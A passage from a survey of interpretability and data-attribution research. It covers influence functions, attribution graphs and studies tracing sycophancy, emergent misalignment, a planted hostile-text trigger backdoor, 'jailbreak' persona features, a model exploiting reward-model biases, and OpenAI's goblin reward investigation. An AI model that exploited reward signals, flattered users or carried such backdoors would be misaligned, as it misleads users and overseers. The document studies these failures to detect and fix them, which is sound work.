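Using only the component's own part of the Hessian treats every other weight as frozen. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 2 for each and 1 between them, and an item's gradient is 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The restricted formula gives no shift in the first weight, while the full formula gives a shift of 0.33 per unit of ε because the first weight readjusts when the second one moves.

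The method also misses effects that reach a component through its inputs. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so data that trains the earlier head can help the induction head without changing the induction head's own weights. The researchers deliberately excluded these effects because adding up influence along the whole path would make it hard to tell which head an item had affected.

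Scoring took 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest Pythia model and 384 for a seven-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. For OLMo 2, and for a few sparse autoencoder features in a small Pythia model, the researchers only read the top samples and did no retraining.

The formula does not require pretraining text. An engineer could use the poem item's DPO gradient for ∇L(item) and the head's direct contribution to "superb" as the probe. The result would estimate how much the labeller's choice strengthened that head, though the paper does not try this.

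The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the top samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised induction scores by 10–16%. *Patterning* (2026) treats this as a general problem of choosing or reweighting training data to produce a desired internal structure, which is the reverse of interpretability.

### From a head to a concept

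Researchers know what an induction head does, so they can write a probe for it. There is no such description of a flattery circuit. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore measure influence on a direction v in the activations of one layer. The direction might come from a sparse autoencoder or from a comparison of flattering and neutral answers. The quantity of interest is how far the activations on a test text point along it:

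f_v = v · a(test text)

influence on the concept = −∇f_v · H⁻¹ · ∇L(item)

The Concept Influence paper argues that ordinary influence functions, which start from a particular answer, tend to find training items with similar wording. In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, which started from the model's internal direction for "evil", pointed to data about crime, conspiracy theories and oppression.

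#### How the cheap versions follow

Kowal and colleagues show that two much cheaper scores are approximations of this formula. The derivation uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each activation at the chosen layer changes when each weight changes. By the chain rule,

∇f_v = J(test)ᵀ · v

∇L(item) = J(item)ᵀ · g

where g is the gradient of the item's loss with respect to the activations. The second line holds for weights up to the chosen layer, which are the only ones that affect f_v. Now replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature:

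influence ≈ −vᵀ · J(test) · J(item)ᵀ · g

The product of the two Jacobians is a square matrix, M. Replacing M with the identity as well leaves

influence ≈ −vᵀ · g

The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. This gives the projection difference, a score that Runjin Chen and colleagues had already proposed in 2025:

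projection difference = v · [a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's answer)]

Dropping the model's own answer gives the vector filter:

vector filter = v · a(prompt, training answer)

Xiao and Aranguri's ranking of preference pairs closely resembles the projection difference, with the rejected answer in place of the model's own.

| Score | Seconds per 1,000 items | Curvature | Effect of training on the weights | Test text |
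|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Projection difference | 142 | No | No | No |
| Vector filter | 57 | No | No | No |

The time for Concept Influence doesn't include computing the inverse Hessian. At these rates, scoring as many items as the OLMo 2 data has pairs would take about five days with Concept Influence and six hours with the vector filter.

The formulas that take less computation have no term for how training on the item would change the model's weights, although the model still uses those weights to compute the activations. They also leave out the test text, which entered only through the matrix M. M plays the same role as K in Ren's analysis, as the overlap that determines whether learning from the poem changes the answer to the business plan. With M set to the identity, the poem item gets a single flattery score, which is the same for business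 plans, love letters and tax questions.

Even the full version covers only some of the weights. Kowal and colleagues took the direction from layer 20 of a 28-layer Qwen model. Weights in later layers can't affect an activation at layer 20, so their gradient is zero. Because EK-FAC treats each layer separately, those weights add nothing to the score, which therefore doesn't reflect any change in how later layers turn the concept into words. Most of the paper's results also use only the attention weights.

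#### Removing the top-ranked items

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings using emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers took four datasets, one each for medical advice, code, political opinions and school mathematics. Half the examples in each were bad, such as wrong solutions to the mathematics problems. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained two models with seven and eight billion weights. A language model then scored the retrained models' answers for evil or sycophancy.

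Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions across the datasets and both traits. In some cases, training on only the top 10–20% of examples produced a more evil model than training on all of them. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset gave a score about ten times as high.

The low-compute scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, and the projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on two of the datasets. The scores were much less reliable on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations are probably a poor guide to what the model will learn from it. If labellers' choices make a model flattering just as indirectly, the low-compute scores could also miss the feedback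 items responsible.

Kowal and colleagues also tested the vector filter on real data, the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Training on all of it raised a Qwen model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The model learned by imitating the answers, without comparing chosen and rejected ones.

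In a smaller experiment, the researchers worked from a changed feature back to the data. They trained a story-writing model with 33 million weights to produce hostile text whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Without knowing the trigger, they used crosscoders to find features that had appeared during this training. Those features separated the trigger examples from ordinary ones with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This is a promising way to connect model diffing with data attribution, but the test is limited, as BehaviorTrace's was, because every bad example contained a fixed trigger.

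### A simple stand-in for a decision

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how training examples affect a decision: whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. They chose 75 sparse autoencoder features that behaved differently on harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from those features. The regression's coefficients W serve as a simple stand-in for the model's refusal policy:

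W = U⁻¹ · XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

X holds the features' activations on the test prompts, Y holds the refusal log-probabilities, and λ keeps the coefficients from growing too large.

For each of 200 training examples, the researchers simulated one gradient step on the whole model and measured what changed. The step can change how strongly features respond to the test prompts (ΔX) and how likely the model is to refuse them (ΔY). The coefficients then shift by

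ΔW ≈ U⁻¹ · (ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU · W)

The two pathways can offset each other, even in a case with one prompt, one feature and no penalty. Suppose a feature for "the user hopes for praise" has an activation of 2 and the model's score for "superb" is 1, so the coefficient is 0.5. If training on the poem item raises only the score, to 1.2, the coefficient rises to 0.6. If training raises only the activation, to 2.5, the coefficient falls to 0.4. If it does both, the coefficient is 0.48, close to the original 0.5. An item can therefore change both the model's activations and its answer and still produce a small ΔW.

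Splitting the effect in this way can still be informative. For one feature, which responds to requests to describe religious or ethnic groups, examples of refusals and helpful answers changed the activation by similar amounts. The refusals had a larger effect on the feature's coefficient because they raised the probability of refusal by more.

The effects of a single example also spread widely. One example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. It raised the coefficient for violent scenes by 0.30, but raised those for religious and ethnic groups by 0.53 and for trivia and other harmless queries by 0.94. Of these methods, this one comes closest to showing what one training example does inside a model.

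But it describes the effect on the regression, which fits the model poorly. On harmful prompts, the regression predicted refusals with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. With equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers, its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. With harmless prompts included, it was 69.6%, compared with 68.0%. Individual coefficients can also mislead. The largest positive one belonged to a feature that is more active when the model complies than when it refuses. Habibi and colleagues think its coefficient offsets others in the regression.

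They also retrained the model without examples whose main effect fell on unrelated features. The table gives the results for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Model | Correct decisions (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0 | 74 |
| All 200 examples | 79.5 | 97 |
| Automatic removal | 80.0 | 96 |
| Removal after human review | 84.0 | 96 |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points from human review is a difference of nine decisions out of 200, and the gain from automatic removal is a difference of one. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test removing the same number of random examples for comparison. The scores may help people decide which examples to read, but these results are weak evidence that the scores identify the examples responsible for excessive refusal.

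### Features that existed before fine-tuning

A feature for flattery could come from pretraining, with labellers' choices only making it more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied the roles of pretraining and fine-tuning in harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another copy on good advice from the same field. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of test questions, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

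The researchers compared the activity of sparse autoencoder features in the two copies. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to harm. Among the rest, training on harmful advice amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "jailbreak" personas, which respond to requests for an assistant without restrictions. It suppressed features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Because the copies differed only in their training data, the comparison shows that the dataset as a whole caused these changes, but it doesn't show which advice changed which feature.

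Vetter and colleagues then steered the well-behaved copies with about 30 hand-picked features per model. One in five of these features produced misaligned answers. The strongest, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, did so 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same lists of changed features had almost no effect in the three models tested. Conversely, strengthening an assistant-identity feature in Llama cut misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%.

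These results show that the features can control the behaviour, but not how much of the fine-tuned models' behaviour depended on them. The features that changed most during fine-tuning did not have the greatest effect when steered. The features that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct it across all three kinds of advice. An engineer who looked only for the features that preference training changed most could easily pick the wrong ones.

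The evidence about pretraining is weaker. The researchers ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. Descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces ranked near the top. The ranking shows only a correlation, since a feature can be active on a page that had no part in forming it. The models' pretraining data is also unpublished, so we don't know whether it included these pages.

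Training on the pages can still strengthen an existing feature. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 pages for each of 23 features, and the feature became more active for 21 of them. But training on pages written by people did not reliably produce misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted the pages as answers to prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

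Prompts and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages worked better, with a rate of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3. Similar material from random pages gave 4.0% under the same settings. The subject of the pages therefore mattered, but so did either the format of the training examples or the language model's wording. A text can activate the right feature without being a likely cause of the behaviour.

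### Preference pairs

Unlike these four studies, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used preference pairs, mainly the 260,000 from OLMo 3's training.

| Study | Training data | Internal target | Does the score include weight changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Pretraining text | One attention head | Yes, for that head |
| Kowal and colleagues | Supervised examples | A direction in one layer | In the full version only |
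| Habibi and colleagues | Supervised examples | A regression on 75 features | Yes, through one simulated step |
| Vetter and colleagues | Supervised examples and web pages | Individual features | No |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Preference pairs | Groups of features | No |

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on supervised examples, then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 24 to compare the chosen and rejected answers before any preference training. They grouped features that tend to be active together, and sorted the pairs into clusters by the features that occur in either answer. For each cluster and each group of features, they computed

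Δ = average (chosen − rejected) in the cluster − average (chosen − rejected) in all other pairs

The second term removes general differences, such as chosen answers being longer. A large positive Δ predicts that DPO will make those features more active on similar material.

The researchers then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9). When the researchers clustered the pairs by prompt instead, the figure fell to 58%, perhaps because many of these clusters contain only about 0.1% of the data. But the prompt clusters led to the more surprising discoveries, including praise for users with nonsensical physics theories, invented web links on sensitive topics, and fan fiction about characters whose wind kills fish. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of its study, gives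 only the 90% figure and promotes a product that will include the method.

DPO should usually strengthen any feature that is more common in the chosen answers, so it is easier to predict the average change than to trace its cause. Testing whether a concept or a cluster of preference pairs is responsible requires changing the training.

Bhalla and colleagues did this in several ways, including removing data and subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

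new reward = reward − λ · concept score

They first planted traits in 5% of the training prompts. One trait made the model mention goblins in about half its answers, and most of the interventions greatly reduced these mentions. But they had built each trait's direction from separate examples, so the experiment tested whether they could suppress a known trait, not whether they could discover one.

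Many pairs in the safety data rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests, often because the request was framed as fiction, and DPO made several models refuse less. Changing the reward was the most consistent remedy in models with 7 to 70 billion weights, increasing refusals of harmful requests without a similar rise in unnecessary refusals. This suggests that the concept plays a role in the behaviour, but the correction can be stronger than the signal in the data, so its success doesn't show how much the suspect pairs contributed.

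The researchers struggled to change one concept without affecting others. When they targeted bold text, for example, emojis and tables often became rarer too. For each of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompts, the best intervention lowered the average rate, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links.

Sycophancy was also difficult. The model already scored high on standard sycophancy tests before DPO, and DPO changed its scores only slightly, apart from the increase on physics questions. Blank and colleagues had found a clear rise with the same pairs, but they tested whether models abandon correct answers when challenged. Hardly any of the pairs contain such a challenge, so comparing features in the chosen and rejected answers would probably do little to predict that behaviour.

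The training stage that produced a behavior can also be hard to identify, as with the fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues searched for telltale wording and removed the preference pairs that contained it, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such fan fiction. They then found a much larger cluster of these stories in the supervised data. They suggest that other preference pairs had amplified a tendency the model learned from that data.

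## From tracing effects to explaining a decision

Influence scores can connect feedback items to an attention head or a feature, and patching can show that the head or feature affects an answer. To explain why a model called one flawed business plan "superb", these results would have to fit together for that particular plan. A complete causal account of the decision would contain four parts:

- The computation: what the model took from the prompt, what it worked out from that, and how this made "superb" more likely than "flawed".
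- The weights: which of the model's numbers carry out each step.
- The items: which feedback items and other training data gave those weights their values.
- The alternatives: what the model would have answered with a different prompt, different activations or different training data.

Evidence for one part of an explanation doesn't establish the other parts. Matlin and colleagues point out that a change to pretraining data can work even if the explanation that suggested it was wrong.

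### How to build an attribution graph

The most detailed tool for the computation is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build one at Anthropic:

1. They train a replacement for the model's MLPs, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards close imitation of the MLPs and penalises having many features active at once.
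2. They fit the replacement model to one prompt. They run the original model, record where each attention head attended, and freeze those attention patterns. At each layer they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation.
3. They draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another.
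4. They prune the graph, usually to about a tenth of its nodes, and group similar features by hand.
5. They test the result by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

Freezing attention makes the contributions add up. For a source s and a target t,

edge(s → t) = activation of s · connection weight from s to t

and the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "praise the work" feature receives +3 from "the user wrote this", +1 from "business plan", −1 from "arithmetic error" and +2 from error terms. The total is 5. If the tests in step 5 agree, this would settle a question that patching left open: the model detected the arithmetic error, but other considerations outweighed it. However, 2 of the 5 points come from error terms, which have no incoming edges and no known meaning.

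The error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, so this match is not evidence of accuracy. Without the error terms, and with attention not held fixed, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

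The intervention tests are better evidence. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded similarly (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

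*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

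### How often the graphs explain an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Because attention is frozen, the graph leaves out some of the most interesting steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show why the attention heads attended to that option rather than the others.

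Error terms can make up most of the graph. When a model refused a request for malware that was written with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity may explain the decision. Haiku has features for declining to answer that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to find out why the declining features were inactive. Likewise, if the "arithmetic error" feature did not activate on the business plan, an ordinary graph would not contain it, and the researcher would have to find it by comparing the plan with a similar one whose error the model did catch.

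### What has improved since

The one-quarter estimate dates from March 2025. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention. A head's attention score for two tokens is a product of their residual streams, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature at the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

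The extension doesn't automatically show why a head did not attend to the other tokens. It also uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, which may make a graph less informative about other prompts.

Researchers could already draw attribution graphs for some open models in 2025, and tools released in 2026 extend this work. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe the OpenMOSS group's graphs for a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model, in which interpretable parts replace both the MLPs and the attention layers. With the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026), training a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-weight Llama model took 17 hours on eight graphics cards. The library's graphs for small models had replacement scores of about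 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the influence on the output started from the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms. One of Anthropic's example graphs scored 0.61, but the models and prompts differ too much for a fair comparison.

Other researchers question whether a replacement is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the parents". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. They also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. Using the original neurons avoids the errors of an imperfect replacement, but the method still ignores some non-linear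 effects when choosing which neurons matter.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features in late layers closely matched single neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. Transcoders were better at picking out very specific things, such as a particular pair of words, so an engineer looking for a feature as specific as "praise for a user's own business plan" might still need a transcoder.

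### From the graph to the weights and the data

Even a perfect attribution graph wouldn't show which of the model's own weights perform a step, because the transcoder's weights replace those of the MLPs. Tracing through neurons helps, because each neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights.

Training a model with far fewer connections helps more. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most of the weights are zero. One circuit closes a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. An early MLP detects quotation marks and classifies them as single or double, and a later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Lin and colleagues report that Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are now trying to interpret individual weights in such a model by writing a short program for each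 weight that correctly predicts when it matters. The second part of a complete account would have to meet roughly this standard, but the model they are studying writes only simple Python.

The third part needs the training data. The method in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* could in principle estimate how much the poem item strengthened one connection between two neurons, but no published study appears to have done this with human preference data. If the cause is spread across many items, as it seems to be for OLMo 3's sycophancy, the list of contributing items might include most of the dataset.

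The difficulty of the fourth part depends on what the alternative changes. Changing the prompt takes seconds and changing activations takes little longer, but changing the training data properly means retraining. The retrained model might also reach the same answer through different neurons, so the engineer would have to trace its computation again. Better tools could reduce many of these problems, but three others would remain even with unlimited computing power.

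### Several explanations can fit equally well

An account of the computation normally includes an algorithm and its location in the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence lead to only one such account. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true.

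At least two algorithms give this result. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then answers yes if at least one is true but not both. The other checks whether A is true without B and whether B is true without A, then answers yes if either is the case. The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, so an explanation of how the network decided should show which one it used.

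Méloux and colleagues found that causal tests could not single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. Several algorithms passed the tests perfectly, and a single algorithm often fitted more than one set of neurons. When they started from subnetworks instead of algorithms, they found many that reproduced the behaviour without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

Language models add another source of variation, because the interpreting tool is itself trained. In one series of transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that only 9,800 of about 32,000 features had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those corresponded to single neurons. In a transcoder with a million features, about 22,000 had a match. Two engineers could therefore draw graphs with different features for the same occurrence of "superb". Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple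 mechanism* confirmed that transcoders can find interesting structure, but also suggested that different sparse models may break down the same mechanism differently.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or let someone control it, and stricter standards that combine several kinds of evidence.

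A language model also offers more chances to tell explanations apart than the tiny network, which has only four possible inputs. Suppose one explanation of the flattery is that the model praises whatever the user wrote, and another is that it matches the user's enthusiasm. Both predict "superb" for an excited author's plan, but they make different predictions for a gloomy author's plan, so an engineer can test them. Where no test separates two explanations, the engineer can still report what they have in common. This approach is good enough for most practical purposes, but it means giving up on identifying the one true sequence of steps.

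### A flexible enough mapping fits anything

The causal tests in these experiments come from a theory called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm and maps its intermediate steps to the network's activations. The researcher then changes a step in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. If the outputs match across many such changes, the algorithm counts as a correct description of the network.

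The definition doesn't limit how complicated the mapping can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible mapping can then identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate step itself, even if the network never does.

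They demonstrated this with a task in which a language model must identify who received something in a sentence with two names. Their mappings achieved 100% agreement in untrained models with random weights. They also found mappings for small trained models that could not do the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions removes the problem, and most researchers already do this. The restriction assumes that models store information along directions in activation space, but there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways, which a linear mapping could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a mapping that is complex enough to capture the model's mechanism but not so complex that it can fit a mechanism the model doesn't use.

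Their results suggest a practical safeguard. The mapping needed for perfect agreement became simpler as training progressed, so its complexity partly reflects what the model has learned. An engineer could set a limit on that complexity in advance and run the same test on an untrained copy of the model. If the proposed flattery algorithm fits the untrained copy just as well, the fit comes from the mapping rather than from anything the model learned. A better fit on the trained model wouldn't prove that the algorithm is right, but it would rule out explanations that fit only because of the mapping.

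### When removing any one item changes nothing

The third obstacle is redundancy in the training data. Suppose that forty items reward flattery, and that the model will call the plan "superb" if the training data contains at least ten of them. (Real training changes the probability gradually, but a sharp threshold makes the problem easier to see.) Removing any one item leaves thirty-nine, so the model still calls the plan "superb". This is an extreme form of the earlier problem with identical items.

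Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their standard example is a forest that burns after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. In an influential account from the early 2000s, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl ask whether the outcome would depend on an event if some other circumstances were different, and they restrict which circumstances one may change. Without the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. Similarly, if thirty of the other flattering items were missing, the answer would depend on the poem item, so that item is also a cause.

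In 2015 Halpern proposed a stricter version that lets one hold other circumstances fixed only as they actually were. The poem item is then not a cause by itself. The causes are sets of 31 items, the smallest number whose removal would change the answer, and the poem item is part of many such sets. Hana Chockler and Halpern had also proposed a measure of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + number of other changes needed before this item matters)

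The poem item's responsibility is 1/31. If all forty items had been necessary, it would have been 1. The value of 1/31 seems more sensible than either "no influence" or "full responsibility", and it makes the labeller's choice a definite part of the explanation.

The theory can also distinguish an item that caused a behavior from one that would have caused it if the first had been missing. An early flattering item may teach the model to prefer praise, so that a similar later item has little effect unless the early one is missing. A developer with a log of the training run can isolate the early item's contribution by holding the later update at its recorded size. The result describes how this run reached its answer, not what a new run would do.

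The same problem occurs inside the model. Kamath and colleagues had to alter features in roughly 3–10% of attention heads to stop Haiku from repeating a name, possibly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't altering, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to satisfy supposed biases of reward models, including higher scores for recipes with chocolate. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, they found parallel routes to that answer. Features for the reward-model biases contributed weakly, while general cooking features contributed more. Pushing the bias features below zero still changed the answer to "vegetables", but this goes further than switching them off, so it doesn't show that they were necessary for the original answer.

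Halpern and Pearl's definitions require a causal model that gives the outcome for every relevant combination of feedback items. Forty items have about a trillion subsets. If the items were interchangeable, only the number left in the data would matter, and 41 training runs would cover every case, not counting repeats with different random seeds. But real feedback items differ, and nobody knows in advance which ones can replace each other. The theory therefore gives a good definition of what to look for, but doesn't much reduce the computation needed to find it.

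### How complete should an explanation be?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for ambition in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that it is unacceptable for people not to understand how very powerful models work, and that recent progress had put something like a brain scan for models within reach. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Attribution graphs were quickly extended to attention, which supports some of this optimism. Reliable detection would still require much less than the four-part account, since a scan could show that a model tends to flatter users without identifying which labels caused the flattery.

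Later that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from complete reverse-engineering towards what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team proposed choosing problems where researchers can measure progress, trying simple methods first, and using complicated ones only if they do better. Much of the evidence on preference data supports this view. For example, removing 8% of OLMo 2's preference pairs cut a harmful behaviour by more than 60% without anyone needing to know which circuits produced it.

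Matlin and colleagues describe another example from pretraining. Removing half the documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxic output by only 33% and made the model worse at predicting text. Researchers then looked at individual tokens and found that common function words and isolated odd tokens had distorted the document scores. Correcting for this and penalising the remaining suspect tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

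The pragmatic approach depends on having something to measure, which an auditor looking for unknown failures lacks. A fuller understanding of the model would be most valuable in that case.

A different proposal is to stop explaining finished models and build ones whose decisions are easier to read. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, with a layer of concepts just before its output. They first created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The model learned to predict these concepts as well as the text. Its score for any word is an exact sum:

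score = contributions of labelled concepts + contributions of unlabelled concepts + remainder

If "superb" scored 6, an engineer might find that 4 points came from a concept for praise, 1.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Suppressing the praise concept would lower the score by a known amount, without requiring a replacement model.

The loss of ability seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. In experiments over a thousandfold range of computing, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly. The reduction did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. These results are good evidence that interpretable models need not be much weaker.

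But the exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still determines how active the praise concept is, and explaining how it does so raises all the earlier difficulties. Madsen and colleagues also connect outputs to training data by retrieving similar passages, but they do not claim to estimate causal influence at the scale of a trillion tokens. A search for the source of "superb" might return the poem item because both contain praise, even if the model would have given the same answer without training on that item.

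## Investigations of deployed models

Developers investigating their own models can use records that outside researchers seldom see, such as the score of every rollout, checkpoints from throughout training and conversations with real users. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such investigations, prompted by complaints, strange transcripts or routine monitoring. Most ended when staff found something to fix, usually well before they had traced the problem to a single human judgement or model weight.

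### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a model's habit being traced to a reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little concern until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

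This time OpenAI looked at which answers contained the word "goblin". ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest. This didn't yet show that training was responsible, since the instruction itself encourages odd metaphors.

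OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of reinforcement learning rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores of rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the rollouts that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that answers mentioning creatures scored higher only because they came from easier tasks. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and rescoring them would show whether the word itself raised the scores. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the size of the score differences. Whether or not the word itself raised the scores, it would spread along with the playfulness.

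The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concludes that the style transferred from answers with the instruction to answers without it. That is plausible, since the same weights produce both, but something else in training could have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't report a second run without the Nerdy reward, which would distinguish the two explanations.

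#### The feedback loop

OpenAI thinks later training data then reinforced the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creatures.
3. The model mentions creatures in more of its rollouts.
4. OpenAI reuses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to imitate those examples and mentions creatures more readily.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

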